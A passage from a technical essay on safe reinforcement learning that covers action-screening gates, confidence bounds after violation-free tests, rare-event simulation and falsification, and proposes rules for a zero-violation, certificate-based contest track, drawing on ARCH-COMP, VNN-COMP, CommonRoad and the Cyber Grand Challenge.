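Finally, the program has to do what the proof assumes at every step. Kushwaha and Biron's filter, for example, relaxed its safety condition when it found no permitted action, so the proof by induction fails at the first step where this happens.

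### The price in return and computing time

A gate has to reject any action it can't verify, so a crude model or a wide margin makes it reject some safe actions too. Krasowski and colleagues warn that, in the extreme case, an automated car would stand at the side of the road forever, avoiding violations without ever reaching its destination.

Shielding can also slow learning. On the lava bridge, the agent without a shield learned almost at once to walk straight ahead, while the shielded agent took much longer to find a safe way across. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the safety limit restricts the agent's choices. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, however, agents with a gate learned about as fast as agents without one, or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore.

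Computing time depends mainly on how many actions the gate must check. Replacement with a fallback controller needs only one check per step, while masking must check every action on the list. Krasowski and colleagues describe how computation grows with problem size but do not report their gates' running times. Their representation of $V$ becomes too computationally demanding for systems with many state variables, and they found few applications of provably safe methods to complex systems or real machines.

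A slow check can also undermine the guarantee. When the gate accepts full acceleration at 5.0 metres, the car has 18 centimetres to spare. If the fallback controller then starts braking 0.05 seconds late, the car travels another 21 centimetres at 4.2 metres per second and hits the wall.

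## How much does a record without violations prove?

A gate's proof depends on its model, so anyone who relies on the real system will also want to see it tested. For most agents in these benchmarks, tests are the only evidence. How much a record without violations proves depends mainly on how many episodes the testers ran.

### The bound after a clean record

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains a violation. If episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ violation-free episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, so

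$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This $p_{\max}$ is the *95% upper confidence bound*.

| Violation-free episodes | Upper bound on $p$ | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | The scored flight at each stage of the 2022 drone contest |
| 20 | 13.9% | One trained policy in the FOCAL tests |
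| 60 | 4.9% | All three FOCAL policies on one task |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | |

Three million episodes of 1,000 steps would take 3 billion steps, 150 times as many as Wagner and colleagues used for each training run. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes the 3 in the approximation to 4.6. One violation in 60 episodes, rather than none, raises the 95% upper bound on the violation rate from 4.9% to 7.7%.

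A short clean record doesn't even prove that an agent meets a budget of 25. After 60 clean episodes, the agent could still violate the constraint in 4.9% of episodes, and if every step of those episodes were unsafe, its average cost would be 49. A tester who doesn't know how bad the unsafe episodes can be needs 119 clean episodes to rule out an average cost above 25.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats episodes as independent draws from the conditions in which people will use the agent. If the test layouts have fewer obstacles than the real building, the bound applies only to the test layouts.

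Steps within an episode are not independent, since a robot far from any hazard will probably be safe on the next step too. Counting steps instead of episodes would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Sixty episodes of 1,000 steps contain 60,000 steps, which would give a bound of 0.005% per step if they were independent.

The policy also has to stay the same throughout the test. Wagner and colleagues measured safety on the latest 50 training episodes, while the policy was still changing. They updated it every 20,000 steps, so if episodes last 1,000 steps, those 50 episodes come from three successive policies. Retraining an agent after a failure also produces a new policy, whose record has to start from zero.

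### Averages over training runs

Researchers usually report a mean and a standard deviation over several training runs. Keswani and colleagues report a cost of 0.00 ± 0.00 for FOCAL on ten tasks. The standard deviation measures how much the runs differed, so if none of them included a violation, it is zero whatever the true risk. An agent that fails in 1% of episodes has a 55% chance of completing 60 episodes without a violation, and it would then score 0.00 ± 0.00.

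Each training run also produces a different policy. Sixty clean episodes give a bound of 4.9% on the average risk of the three policies, but each policy has only 20 episodes, which give a bound of 13.9% on its own risk. The evidence about a fourth policy, not yet trained, is weaker still. Even if all three policies were known to be safe, the upper bound on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy would be 63%, because $1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$.

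### Picking the winner after the test

In a contest, the organisers look for an entry with a clean record, and with enough entries they will probably find one by luck. An entry that fails in 1% of episodes passes a test of 100 episodes with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If 20 such entries compete, about seven of them should pass, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^{20} \approx 0.9999.$$

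The winner's clean record is therefore almost no evidence that it is safer than the others. Making the bound hold for all 20 entries together means dividing the 0.05 chance of error by 20, which raises the bound after 100 clean episodes from 3% to 5.8%. The same problem arises when a team trains 20 policies and submits the one with the cleanest record, or keeps resubmitting to a leaderboard until it passes. Retesting only the winner, on episodes that weren't used to choose it, restores the ordinary bound.

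### The limits of waiting for failures

Engineers met this problem long before safe reinforcement learning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software whose probability of failure on a 10-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the program is this reliable, all the copies would have to run without failure for three times as long.

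The two NASA researchers also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as engineers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Faster testing helps only some systems. A program that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli add that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks avoid that difficulty because the cost function checks every step automatically. A simulator can also run faster than real time, but the resulting bound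 applies to the simulator.

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If a policy proposes an unsafe action in one episode in 1,000 and a gate misses one unsafe action in 1,000, the combined risk is one in a million only under that assumption, and a faulty sensor could mislead both at once. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence for separately written versions of a program, because no experiment can confirm it at such low failure rates.

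*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the clean-record formula to autonomous cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars do cause deaths at that rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

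### Making rare failures less rare

If a violation occurs with probability $p$ per episode, ordinary random testing needs on the order of $1/p$ episodes to see one, and about 100 times as many to measure $p$ to within 10%. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) puts the practical limit of this approach at a probability of around one in a million. In simulation, testers can reduce the number of episodes needed by concentrating on dangerous situations.

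Methods that need fewer runs are called *rare-event simulation*. One of them divides the path to failure into stages, such as getting within a metre of an obstacle and then within half a metre. The tester saves the state of each run that reaches a stage and starts new runs from there. If there are six stages and one run in ten gets through each, the risk of failure is one in a million, but 1,000 runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate. The method needs a measure of how close the robot is to failing. Since the usual benchmark cost ignores near misses, the tester has to get distances from the simulator instead.

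With *importance sampling*, the tester starts episodes in dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then corrects for the difference. Suppose 1% of ordinary episodes start next to a hazard, and the tester raises that share to 50%. Each violation in those episodes then counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a violation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a version that learns where to sample as it goes, and reports accurate estimates of probabilities down to one in 100,000 from fairly small samples.

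An estimate still needs a bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the weighted violations over $N$ episodes, $\hat V$ is their variance, and $W_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. They keep $W_{\max}$ small by always drawing some episodes from the ordinary distribution.

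If the tester finds no violations, this bound is worse than $3/n$, because its first two terms are zero but its last is at least $8.6/N$ at 95% confidence. The method is useful when the tester knows where failures happen and wants to measure how common they are. Even then, the gain can be small. In a test with a simulated quadrotor whose true failure rate was about 1.37%, a million samples gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. Dietrich and colleagues' method had learned to sample a region more heavily, but that region did not contain all the failures.

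### Searching for a violation

*Falsification* is a search for a case that breaks a requirement. After each simulation, the program calculates a margin, which is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it did not. It then looks for inputs that make the margin smaller. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the car's top speed in that time. If the driver holds full throttle and then eases off, the car reaches 119.6, for a margin of 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the requirement.

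Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed LLM-Falsifier, a program that uses a language model to propose inputs, and compared it with tools from an annual competition. One of these tools, FReaK, learns a simplified model of the system and searches that model. Each method had ten attempts at each requirement. The table gives the average number of simulations in successful attempts.

| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
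|---|---|---|---|
| The car stays within the speed limit | Never succeeded | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| An F-16's safety system keeps it from hitting the ground | Never succeeded | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After shifting into first gear, the car stays there for 2.5 seconds | 923 (1 attempt in 10) | 8.7 | Never succeeded |
| A levitating magnet settles near its target position | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97 (1 attempt in 10) |

Random sampling, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, tested the speed limit 15,000 times without finding a violation. By the formula for clean records, the risk is below 0.02%, which is probably true for randomly chosen pedal positions. But a real driver could easily hold the throttle down for 20 seconds, so the bound is badly misleading about the risk on the road.

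A failed search doesn't give a bound on the violation rate, because the program chose its inputs instead of drawing them from the conditions of use. LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of the first-gear rule, although FReaK found one in every attempt. LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, but a higher limit doesn't guarantee success either. In the 2026 competition, two established search tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, missed the speed violation in all ten attempts, with up to 1,500 simulations each (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). CRLFal, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause violations, found one every time, after 31 simulations on average.

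A violation is much easier to confirm than its absence. Competitors submit the inputs that broke each requirement, and the organisers check them independently. These checks have caught errors. For example, the tool FalCAuN incorrectly reported some violations because it ignored what happened between sampled moments.

### Testing the assumptions behind a certificate

A certificate covers every case within its assumptions, including full throttle in the car example and cases too rare to turn up in any test. If an assumption is false, the proof won't show it, but tests on the real system or in a more detailed simulator can.

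Dietrich and colleagues simulated one car following another. They took a set of positions and speeds from which the following car can avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 m/s², then limited its braking to 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision, all in a small region near the edge of the set. Importance sampling aimed at that region approached the true rate much faster than random tests did. A hundred random tests would have a 43% chance of missing the problem, and a tester would need about 350 to have a 95% chance of seeing a collision. Measuring the brakes directly would be far quicker, since one hard stop would show that they deliver 3 m/s² instead of 8.

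*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, so people already have some confidence in its safety, and the message's question is how much failure-free driving adds to that confidence.

The same reasoning applies to a certificate. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that its assumptions hold, in which case there will be no violations, and thinks that otherwise the system will fail in 1% of episodes. By Bayes' rule, 100 clean episodes raise the engineer's confidence to

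$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{100}} \approx 96\%,$$

and 500 raise it to 99.9%. But if a false assumption would cause a failure in only one episode in 10,000, the same 500 clean episodes raise it from 90% to just 90.4%.

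## What would a zero-violation contest track have to change?

As of December 2026, no established reinforcement learning contest appears to require both zero violations and a certificate. The 2022 drone contest accepted only clean flights, though it judged only the last flight at each level. Several contests for verification software award points for proofs. A zero-violation track would have to combine rules like these and add some that no major contest seems to have tried.

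### Start states with a safe way forward

A zero-violation rule is fair only if every episode can finish without a violation. Whether that is possible depends on the starting state. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the largest set of safe states from which some policy can stay safe forever, and assumes that every training episode starts inside it. A contest would need to start every scored episode inside this set too.

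Keeping the starting state within the stated limits isn't enough. In an invented example, a drone has to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2 metres, and its thrust can vary from zero to twice its weight. It can therefore accelerate up or down at $g$. From a height $z$ between 0 and 2 metres and a vertical speed $v$, it can stay safe only if

$$0 \le z + \frac{v\,|v|}{2g} \le 2.$$

Suppose the organisers pick starting heights between 0.2 and 1.8 metres and speeds between −3 and 3 metres per second, all equally likely. Every start is inside the limits, but in about 2.6% of them the drone is moving too fast to avoid the floor or the ceiling. Even a perfect controller would have only a 7% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation.

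The organisers can calculate the solvable set exactly for a system this simple. For harder systems, they could run a fallback controller from each proposed start and keep only the starts where they can prove the controller stays safe. This would discard some solvable starts, which does no harm.

The organisers would also have to check that an agent can do the task safely, since hazards may surround the goal. A reference planner that reaches the goal safely would show that the layout is usable. The "impossible" tracking task in safe-control-gym could stay, because a drone can obey the limits by cutting off part of the path, but the organisers would have to set a required score that allows for this.

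### Published dynamics and bounded disturbances

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* points out that nobody can guarantee that a hard constraint holds at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. A track that counts violations during learning therefore has to publish a model of the system. Safe-control-gym already does this by giving controllers the equations of motion.

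A zero-violation track would also have to limit the size of disturbances. In one robustness test, Yuan and colleagues added noise from a normal distribution to the controller's actions. Such noise is usually small, but it has no maximum. Suppose a drone's safety margin absorbs disturbances of up to four standard deviations, and any larger one toward the boundary causes a violation. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 3%. With a margin of five standard deviations, it falls to about 1 in 3,500, but no margin makes it zero.

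The organisers could fix this by redrawing any value beyond three standard deviations, which would affect about one draw in 370. Controllers could then plan for the worst case. Real wind can exceed a published maximum, so the guarantee would cover only the stated conditions. Engineers already design to such limits, which Oh and colleagues compare to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system must never suffer a given kind of failure.

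Unless the robot can always escape a moving obstacle, the organisers have to publish either the obstacle's path or a region that it never leaves. A speed limit alone is not enough, because an obstacle that moves at up to 0.5 metres per second can travel 10 metres in 20 seconds and may reach a parked robot.

The organisers could publish the model and still leave the agent something to learn. For example, they could state that a drone's mass is within 10% of a given value but keep the exact figure secret. A gate would allow for the whole range, while the agent would learn the true mass and fly faster as a result. The organisers would need to run this learning phase on their own server and count violations at every step, because they can't count them when teams train on their own computers.

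### Checking between control steps

A violation can begin and end between two checks. Teetaert and colleagues report that the ground station sent the drone 30 commands per second in the 2022 contest's real flights. At that rate, a drone flying at 3 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between commands and could clip the corner of an obstacle on the way.

Safe-control-gym reports constraint violations once per environment step, but its physics engine can run at 1,000 steps per second. If the organisers checked the constraints on every physics step, the same drone would move only 3 millimetres between checks. To catch any collision between checks, they could also treat each obstacle as 1.5 millimetres larger in every direction, because every point on the drone's path is within 1.5 millimetres of a checked position. A few very near misses would then count as collisions.

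The constraint must apply at each moment. The track should publish a function that is above zero exactly when the system violates the constraint, as safe-control-gym does. A cost total can't replace this function, and neither can a graded cost that rounds to zero near a hazard's edge.

### Which environments would convert

| Environment | Suitable for a certified track? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
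| Cart-pole and quadrotors in safe-control-gym | Yes | The equations and the physics engine differ slightly, so the published error bounds have to cover the difference. |
| Goal tasks with the Point or Car robot in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Probably | The suites don't supply equations of motion, so the organisers would have to derive them. |
| Button tasks with the same robots | Only after changes | Moving obstacles can hit a robot that has stopped. |
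| Push tasks with the same robots | Perhaps | The model has to cover friction and contact with the box. |
| Tasks with legged robots | Not yet | Each footstep changes the dynamics abruptly, and a robot that stops in mid-stride may fall. |
| Tasks that provide only camera images | Not yet | A proof would have to cover errors in working out the robot's position from the image. |

These judgements are inferences from how the suites work, since nobody seems to have converted them for such a contest. Oh and colleagues provide some support for the second row. They observed no violations while training agents with a safety filter on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and the agents' final performance matched or exceeded that of agents without a filter.

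They also prove that a filter need not lower the best achievable return. If the filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest safe set, an agent trained with it can do as well as the best policy that obeys the constraint. Most practical filters are more restrictive, because their designers can't calculate the largest safe set.

### What a certificate would have to prove

A certificate for this track would be a proof that the system never breaks a constraint during an episode, from any permitted start and under any permitted disturbance. A team could prove this directly for its trained neural network, or it could add a gate that screens the network's actions and prove that the gate prevents violations.

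The direct approach has a precedent in ARCH-COMP, an annual event for tools that analyse continuous systems. One of its categories covers neural networks that control machines. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In most of the benchmarks, a tool had to prove that the controller behaves correctly from every starting state in a given range. The table gives the time three of the tools took.

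| Property to prove | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there | 33 seconds | 58 minutes | Not proved |
| A robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, after ordinary training | 412 seconds | 135 seconds | Not proved |
| The same, after training designed for robustness | 2 seconds | 22 seconds | 8 seconds |
| A docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit that depends on distance | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

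The second and third rows show two controllers trained with reinforcement learning for the same navigation task. Training the robust controller on sets of possible states instead of single states made it far easier to verify. A track that required certificates would give teams a reason to train this way.

Some of the proofs cover only a small fraction of the original starting conditions. CORA proved that a controller balances the cart-pole, but only after the team shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original size, leaving $0.4^4$, or 2.6%, of the starting conditions by volume. JuliaReach completed the quadrotor proof only after its team shrank six starting ranges to 1% of their original size, leaving a trillionth of the volume.

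None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. A gate avoids this size limit because its proof doesn't depend on the network that proposes the actions. The team would have to certify the gate's safe set, its fallback controller and the program that runs them. A gate is more practical for a reinforcement learning contest, although ARCH-COMP offers no precedent for scoring one.

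The model must also specify the controller's timing. On an ARCH-COMP pendulum benchmark, three tools modeled a controller that picks an action at fixed intervals and holds it until the next one, and they proved the property. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems, but a contest can score only one of them.

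### Who checks the certificate

A team's own software shouldn't make the final check of the team's proof. SV-COMP, the annual contest for software verification, already uses a separate program for this. A verifier produces a *witness*, which records the evidence for its verdict, and another program, called a validator, checks the witness. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on three verifiers and one validator for one newly added format.

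VNN-COMP, a contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks, shows the problem with skipping this step. A tool can report that a property holds or that some input violates it. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. Otherwise the organisers accept that the property holds. A wrong "holds" can therefore earn full points if no rival finds a counterexample.

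That is a reasonable way to settle disputes between tools, but a zero-violation track couldn't rely on it. The track would need a certificate format that an independent checker can read, and the field lacks even some basic standards. Sasaki and colleagues still describe their benchmarks' requirements in plain text files and suggest that a standard format would help new tools take part.

### Hidden tests and adversarial search

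A valid certificate shows only that the system is safe in the model, so the organisers would still have to test the entry itself. In CommonRoad's *Competition for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles 2021* (2021), teams submitted their software, and a server ran it on 200 hidden scenarios. If an entry completed 200 independent scenarios without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate would be about 1.5%.

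The organisers should draw the random seed after the deadline and publish it after the contest, so teams can repeat the tests. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used generators with known seeds in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) write in *House Rules* that they wanted a repeated round with the same inputs to give the same scores.

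Random tests can miss rare failures, so the track should also let rival teams attack each entry. An attacker would choose a permitted starting state and a sequence of permitted disturbances, and the organisers would replay them in the simulator. Any violation in the replay would count against the entry. ARCH-COMP already has a category for programs that search for violations, but those programs attack benchmark systems supplied in advance.

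The Cyber Grand Challenge let competitors attack each other. In the final, they could download and study rivals' repaired programs, then launch up to ten attacks per round against each one. They succeeded against only 20 of the 82 sets of flawed programs, though the contest's designers had put at least one flaw in each set. An entry that survives its rivals' attacks may therefore still be unsafe, so the organisers of a zero-violation contest would need strong attack programs of their own.

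Attacks also need limits. Failed attacks carried no penalty in the Cyber Grand Challenge, so some teams sent attacks that were little more than random guesses. Another team planted a decoy flaw that appeared on ordinary analysis computers but was unreachable on the contest's machines, and rivals wasted attacks on it. A zero-violation track could cap the number of attempts and run every attack on the same system it uses for scoring. A successful attack should remove the unsafe entry but earn the attacker no points. Otherwise, a team might enter a second, deliberately flawed agent under another name and collect points for breaking it.

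### A deadline for each decision

The 2022 drone contest enforced no limit on computing time, which is why Ekuflie's controller flew more cautiously on the real drone than in simulation. CommonRoad limited each entry to two processor cores and six hours for all 200 scenarios, an average of 108 seconds per scenario, but a planner could still spend a minute on a single decision. A robot that runs at 30 commands per second needs each command within 33 milliseconds.

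Measuring that time fairly is hard. Price and colleagues advise against scoring by elapsed time, because small differences in how a computer schedules its work can change the result. They got repeatable measurements only after moving their whole system to another operating system and tuning it carefully. One competitor also put infinite loops in its attacks, which could slow down a rival's other programs. Counting processor cycles and running each entry on its own machine would avoid much of this.

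The rules should specify what happens when an answer is late. The simplest choice is for the simulator to run a fallback action that the entry supplied on the previous step. The certificate would then have to cover late answers too, and a slow policy would earn a lower return but remain safe.

### When the organisers' model is wrong

A certified agent could break a constraint because the organisers published a faulty model. Disqualifying the team would be unfair, but ignoring the violation would hide a serious problem. No contest described here has a rule for this case, so the following is only a suggestion.

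The simulator can log every state, action and disturbance. After a violation, the organisers would check whether the published model allowed each state to follow from the previous state and action. If the model allowed every step, the fault lies in the certificate or the team's software, and the entry is disqualified. If the model did not allow some earlier step, the organisers would cancel that scenario for all entries, correct the model and let every team submit again.

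Suppose that, under the rules, wind can change a drone's acceleration by at most 0.5 m/s². If the drone hits a wall, the organisers are at fault if the log shows a change of 0.8 m/s² from wind shortly before the crash, and the team is at fault if the change never exceeded the limit.

Teams might look for places where the model is wrong and steer towards them to get scenarios cancelled when they expect to do badly. Replacing each cancelled scenario with one of similar difficulty would remove most of the benefit of doing this. The organisers should also publish how many scenarios they cancelled, because in real use each of those flights would have ended in a crash, whoever was to blame.

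It is better to settle such rules beforehand. In VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexample files left out the network's output or gave one that differed from the organisers' calculation. The rules were ambiguous about this, so the organisers had to decide during the evaluation to ignore the submitted outputs and recompute them.

### How other contests penalise a failure

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one. If a tool is right with probability $p$, guessing is worthwhile when

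$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0,$$

which means when $p$ is above 93.75%. On 100 problems, a tool that guesses and gets 95 right scores $950 - 750 = 200$. A careful tool that proves 19 answers and leaves the rest unknown scores 190. The penalty is large, but a tool can still make enough correct guesses to pay for its mistakes.

Under CommonRoad's *Discussion about competition rules*, the organisers reject any solution with a collision but only add a penalty to the score for breaking a traffic rule. A zero-violation track could likewise set a hard limit on collisions and only penalise wear or energy use. But CommonRoad rejects only the solution for the scenario where the collision happened, and the team with the most first places wins, so a planner that crashes in 10 of 200 scenarios can still win.

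| Contest | Effect of one failure | Can the entry still win? |
|---|---|---|
| VNN-COMP 2025 | It loses 150 points. | Yes |
| CommonRoad 2021 | It loses the scenario in which it collided. | Yes |
| 2022 drone contest | It loses the stage, if the failure is in the last episode. | Yes |
| Cyber Grand Challenge final | Its score for that program is halved for the round. | Yes |
| ARCH-COMP 2026, neural network controllers | The report lists the result. | There is no winner. |

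Disqualifying an entry for a single violation would therefore be stricter than any of these precedents. It would also make results depend more on luck. An agent that fails in one episode in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 test episodes, and another agent with the same risk would probably pass. This is hard to avoid, because a track that allows one violation no longer has a target of zero.

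### Keeping out agents that do nothing

The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge faced a problem very like that of the robot that stands still. Price and colleagues note that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. They therefore multiplied three factors, a formula that DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives as

$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}.$$

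Availability measures whether the repaired program still works and how much slower or larger it has become. If the program fails every functional test, both availability and the whole score are zero. The evaluation factor rewards a team for demonstrating flaws.

Small changes to the factors had large effects. In the qualifying round, the security factor was zero unless the repair stopped at least one of the organisers' own attacks. In the final, it was 2 if no rival had broken the program and 1 if a rival had. Price and colleagues give the scores a team would earn with different strategies. Their scores for the final assume a single opponent that does nothing.

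| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the program and attack | 4 | 4 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Leave the flawed program unchanged | 0 | 2 |

A team that left a flawed program unrepaired scored nothing for it in the qualifying round, but in the final it scored as much as it would have with a perfect repair if nobody attacked. A team that installed a repair also lost its whole score for that program for one round. Because rivals broke so few programs, Price and colleagues conclude that teams would have scored better by waiting for a successful attack before repairing anything.

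A zero-violation track could prevent idling with a minimum task score. Returns have different scales, and in safe-control-gym a return of 0 is perfect, so the minimum should be relative to two reference controllers:

$$\text{task score} = \frac{J - J_{\text{idle}}}{J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{idle}}}.$$

$J$ is the entry's average return, $J_{\text{idle}}$ is that of a safe controller that ignores the task, and $J_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a simple certified controller supplied by the organisers. If these returns are −160, −400 and −100, the entry scores 0.8. A minimum score of 0.25 would exclude idle agents without demanding much skill.

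The organisers should report how often the gate overrode each policy but leave this out of the ranking. Users can tell from a high figure that the policy would be unsafe if the gate failed. If overrides lowered a team's score, teams could avoid the penalty by building the gate into the policy so that it never proposes a forbidden action, without making the system any safer.

### Ranking four entries

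Suppose four agents enter a task where an idle robot has a return of 0 and the reference controller has a return of 10. Agents C and D have valid certificates and trained behind a gate, so they took no unsafe steps during training. Agents A and B both took unsafe steps, A more than B.

| Agent | Return | Safety evidence | Result under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 24 unsafe steps per episode | Disqualified |
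| B | 14 | No violations in 1,000 tests, no certificate | First among uncertified entries |
| C | 9 | Certificate, no violations in tests | First among certified entries |
| D | 0 | Certificate, no violations in tests | Unranked, below the minimum task score |

With Safety Gym's usual budget of 25, all four agents satisfy the constraint. Safety Gym's rule then compares their return and their cost rate during training. C ranks above D because it has a higher return and the same cost rate. The rule can't rank any other pair, because the agent with the higher return also has the higher cost rate. Safety-Gymnasium doesn't count cost during training, and A would rank first under it.

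If the contest multiplied scores, as the Cyber Grand Challenge did, the choice between B and C would depend on the multiplier. If an agent's return counts in full when its tests show no violations and as zero otherwise, B wins by 14 to 9. If a certificate also doubles the score, C wins by 18 to 14, but B would win again with a return of 19. Any such multiplier fixes how much extra return makes up for a missing proof, and separate tiers avoid having to choose that amount.

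The choice of agent would still depend on the job. After 1,000 tests without a violation, B could still commit violations in up to 0.3% of episodes, though its true rate may be far lower. C's certificate rules out violations as long as the model is right. Someone who needs a robot to work near people has good reason to accept C's lower return if they have checked the model against the real machine.

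### Are the tasks too simple?

One objection is that a certified track would be limited to cart-poles, small drones and wheeled robots, while the most interesting work involves legged machines and cameras. The ARCH-COMP results support this objection. The 2026 event used the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, and the tools proved essentially the same properties. Some tools became much faster, with JuliaReach cutting its time on one double-pendulum benchmark from 40 minutes to 14, but the docking problem remained unsolved.

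Gates weaken the objection because they work with policies of any size, but someone still has to model the machine and calculate a safe set. For now, a certified track would show how well agents can perform under a real guarantee on simple systems, but not which algorithm is best for a walking robot.

### Would teams exploit the rules?

Teams will look for behaviour that satisfies the written constraint but defeats its purpose, as happened in the Cyber Grand Challenge. The organisers penalised repaired programs that used more memory or processor time, because they wanted precise repairs instead of general-purpose defences. They had padded the very small programs with unnecessary data and calculations so that a modest repair wouldn't look like a large increase in resource use. Teams could remove the padding and use the freed memory and processor time for the general-purpose defences that the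 penalty was meant to discourage.

A robotics track would have similar loopholes. If organisers rank the safe entries by return, the winner will probably pass as close to obstacles as the rules allow. Organisers who want robots to stay half a metre from people therefore have to put that distance into the constraint.

Keeping the scoring secret doesn't prevent such tactics. DARPA gave teams only approximate tools for estimating performance, partly to discourage gaming the scores, and some teams misunderstood what it was measuring. Price and colleagues recommend publishing the measurements clearly and testing the scoring rules beforehand with imaginary teams that do nothing, only attack or only defend. A zero-violation track needs to keep only its test scenarios secret, and its imaginary entries should include an idle robot, a reckless one and one designed to make the simulator fail.

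These precautions won't find every loophole. When judges see plainly dangerous but legal behaviour, they should publish it and correct the constraint for the next contest. Disqualifying the entry afterwards would replace a rule that a program can check with the judges' opinion.

### Would anyone finish?

Strict rules might leave a contest with no winner. Of the 36 teams registered for the Dynamic Systems Lab's 2022 drone contest, only three are known to have scored, even though it required no proofs. VNN-COMP 2025 attracted eight teams, one of which withdrew, and ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers had four tools in 2026.

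Uncertified entries would compete in the second tier. They would face the same tests and attacks, and one violation would still disqualify them. The organisers would run the best entry through a fresh set of tests before announcing a winner, in case its clean record was luck.

The reference controller would also ensure that the certified tier is never empty. If no team beat it, that would still be a useful result, because it would show that learning had not yet improved on a simple safe design.

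Teams could also earn credit for partial proofs. An agent certified for only some starting states could decline to start from the others and earn the idle return for those episodes. If all starts were equally likely, an agent whose certificate covered the same fraction of them as CORA's cart-pole proof would attempt only about one episode in 39. Its score would be low, but its team could raise it by extending the proof to more starting states. This works only where a robot can safely refuse to start, as a drone on the ground can.

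The second tier may attract most of the teams and attention, because uncertified agents will often have higher returns with no gate to restrict them. The organisers could counter this by reserving the main prize for certified entries and never publishing a combined ranking. Even then, researchers could quote an uncertified agent's higher return without mentioning its tier.
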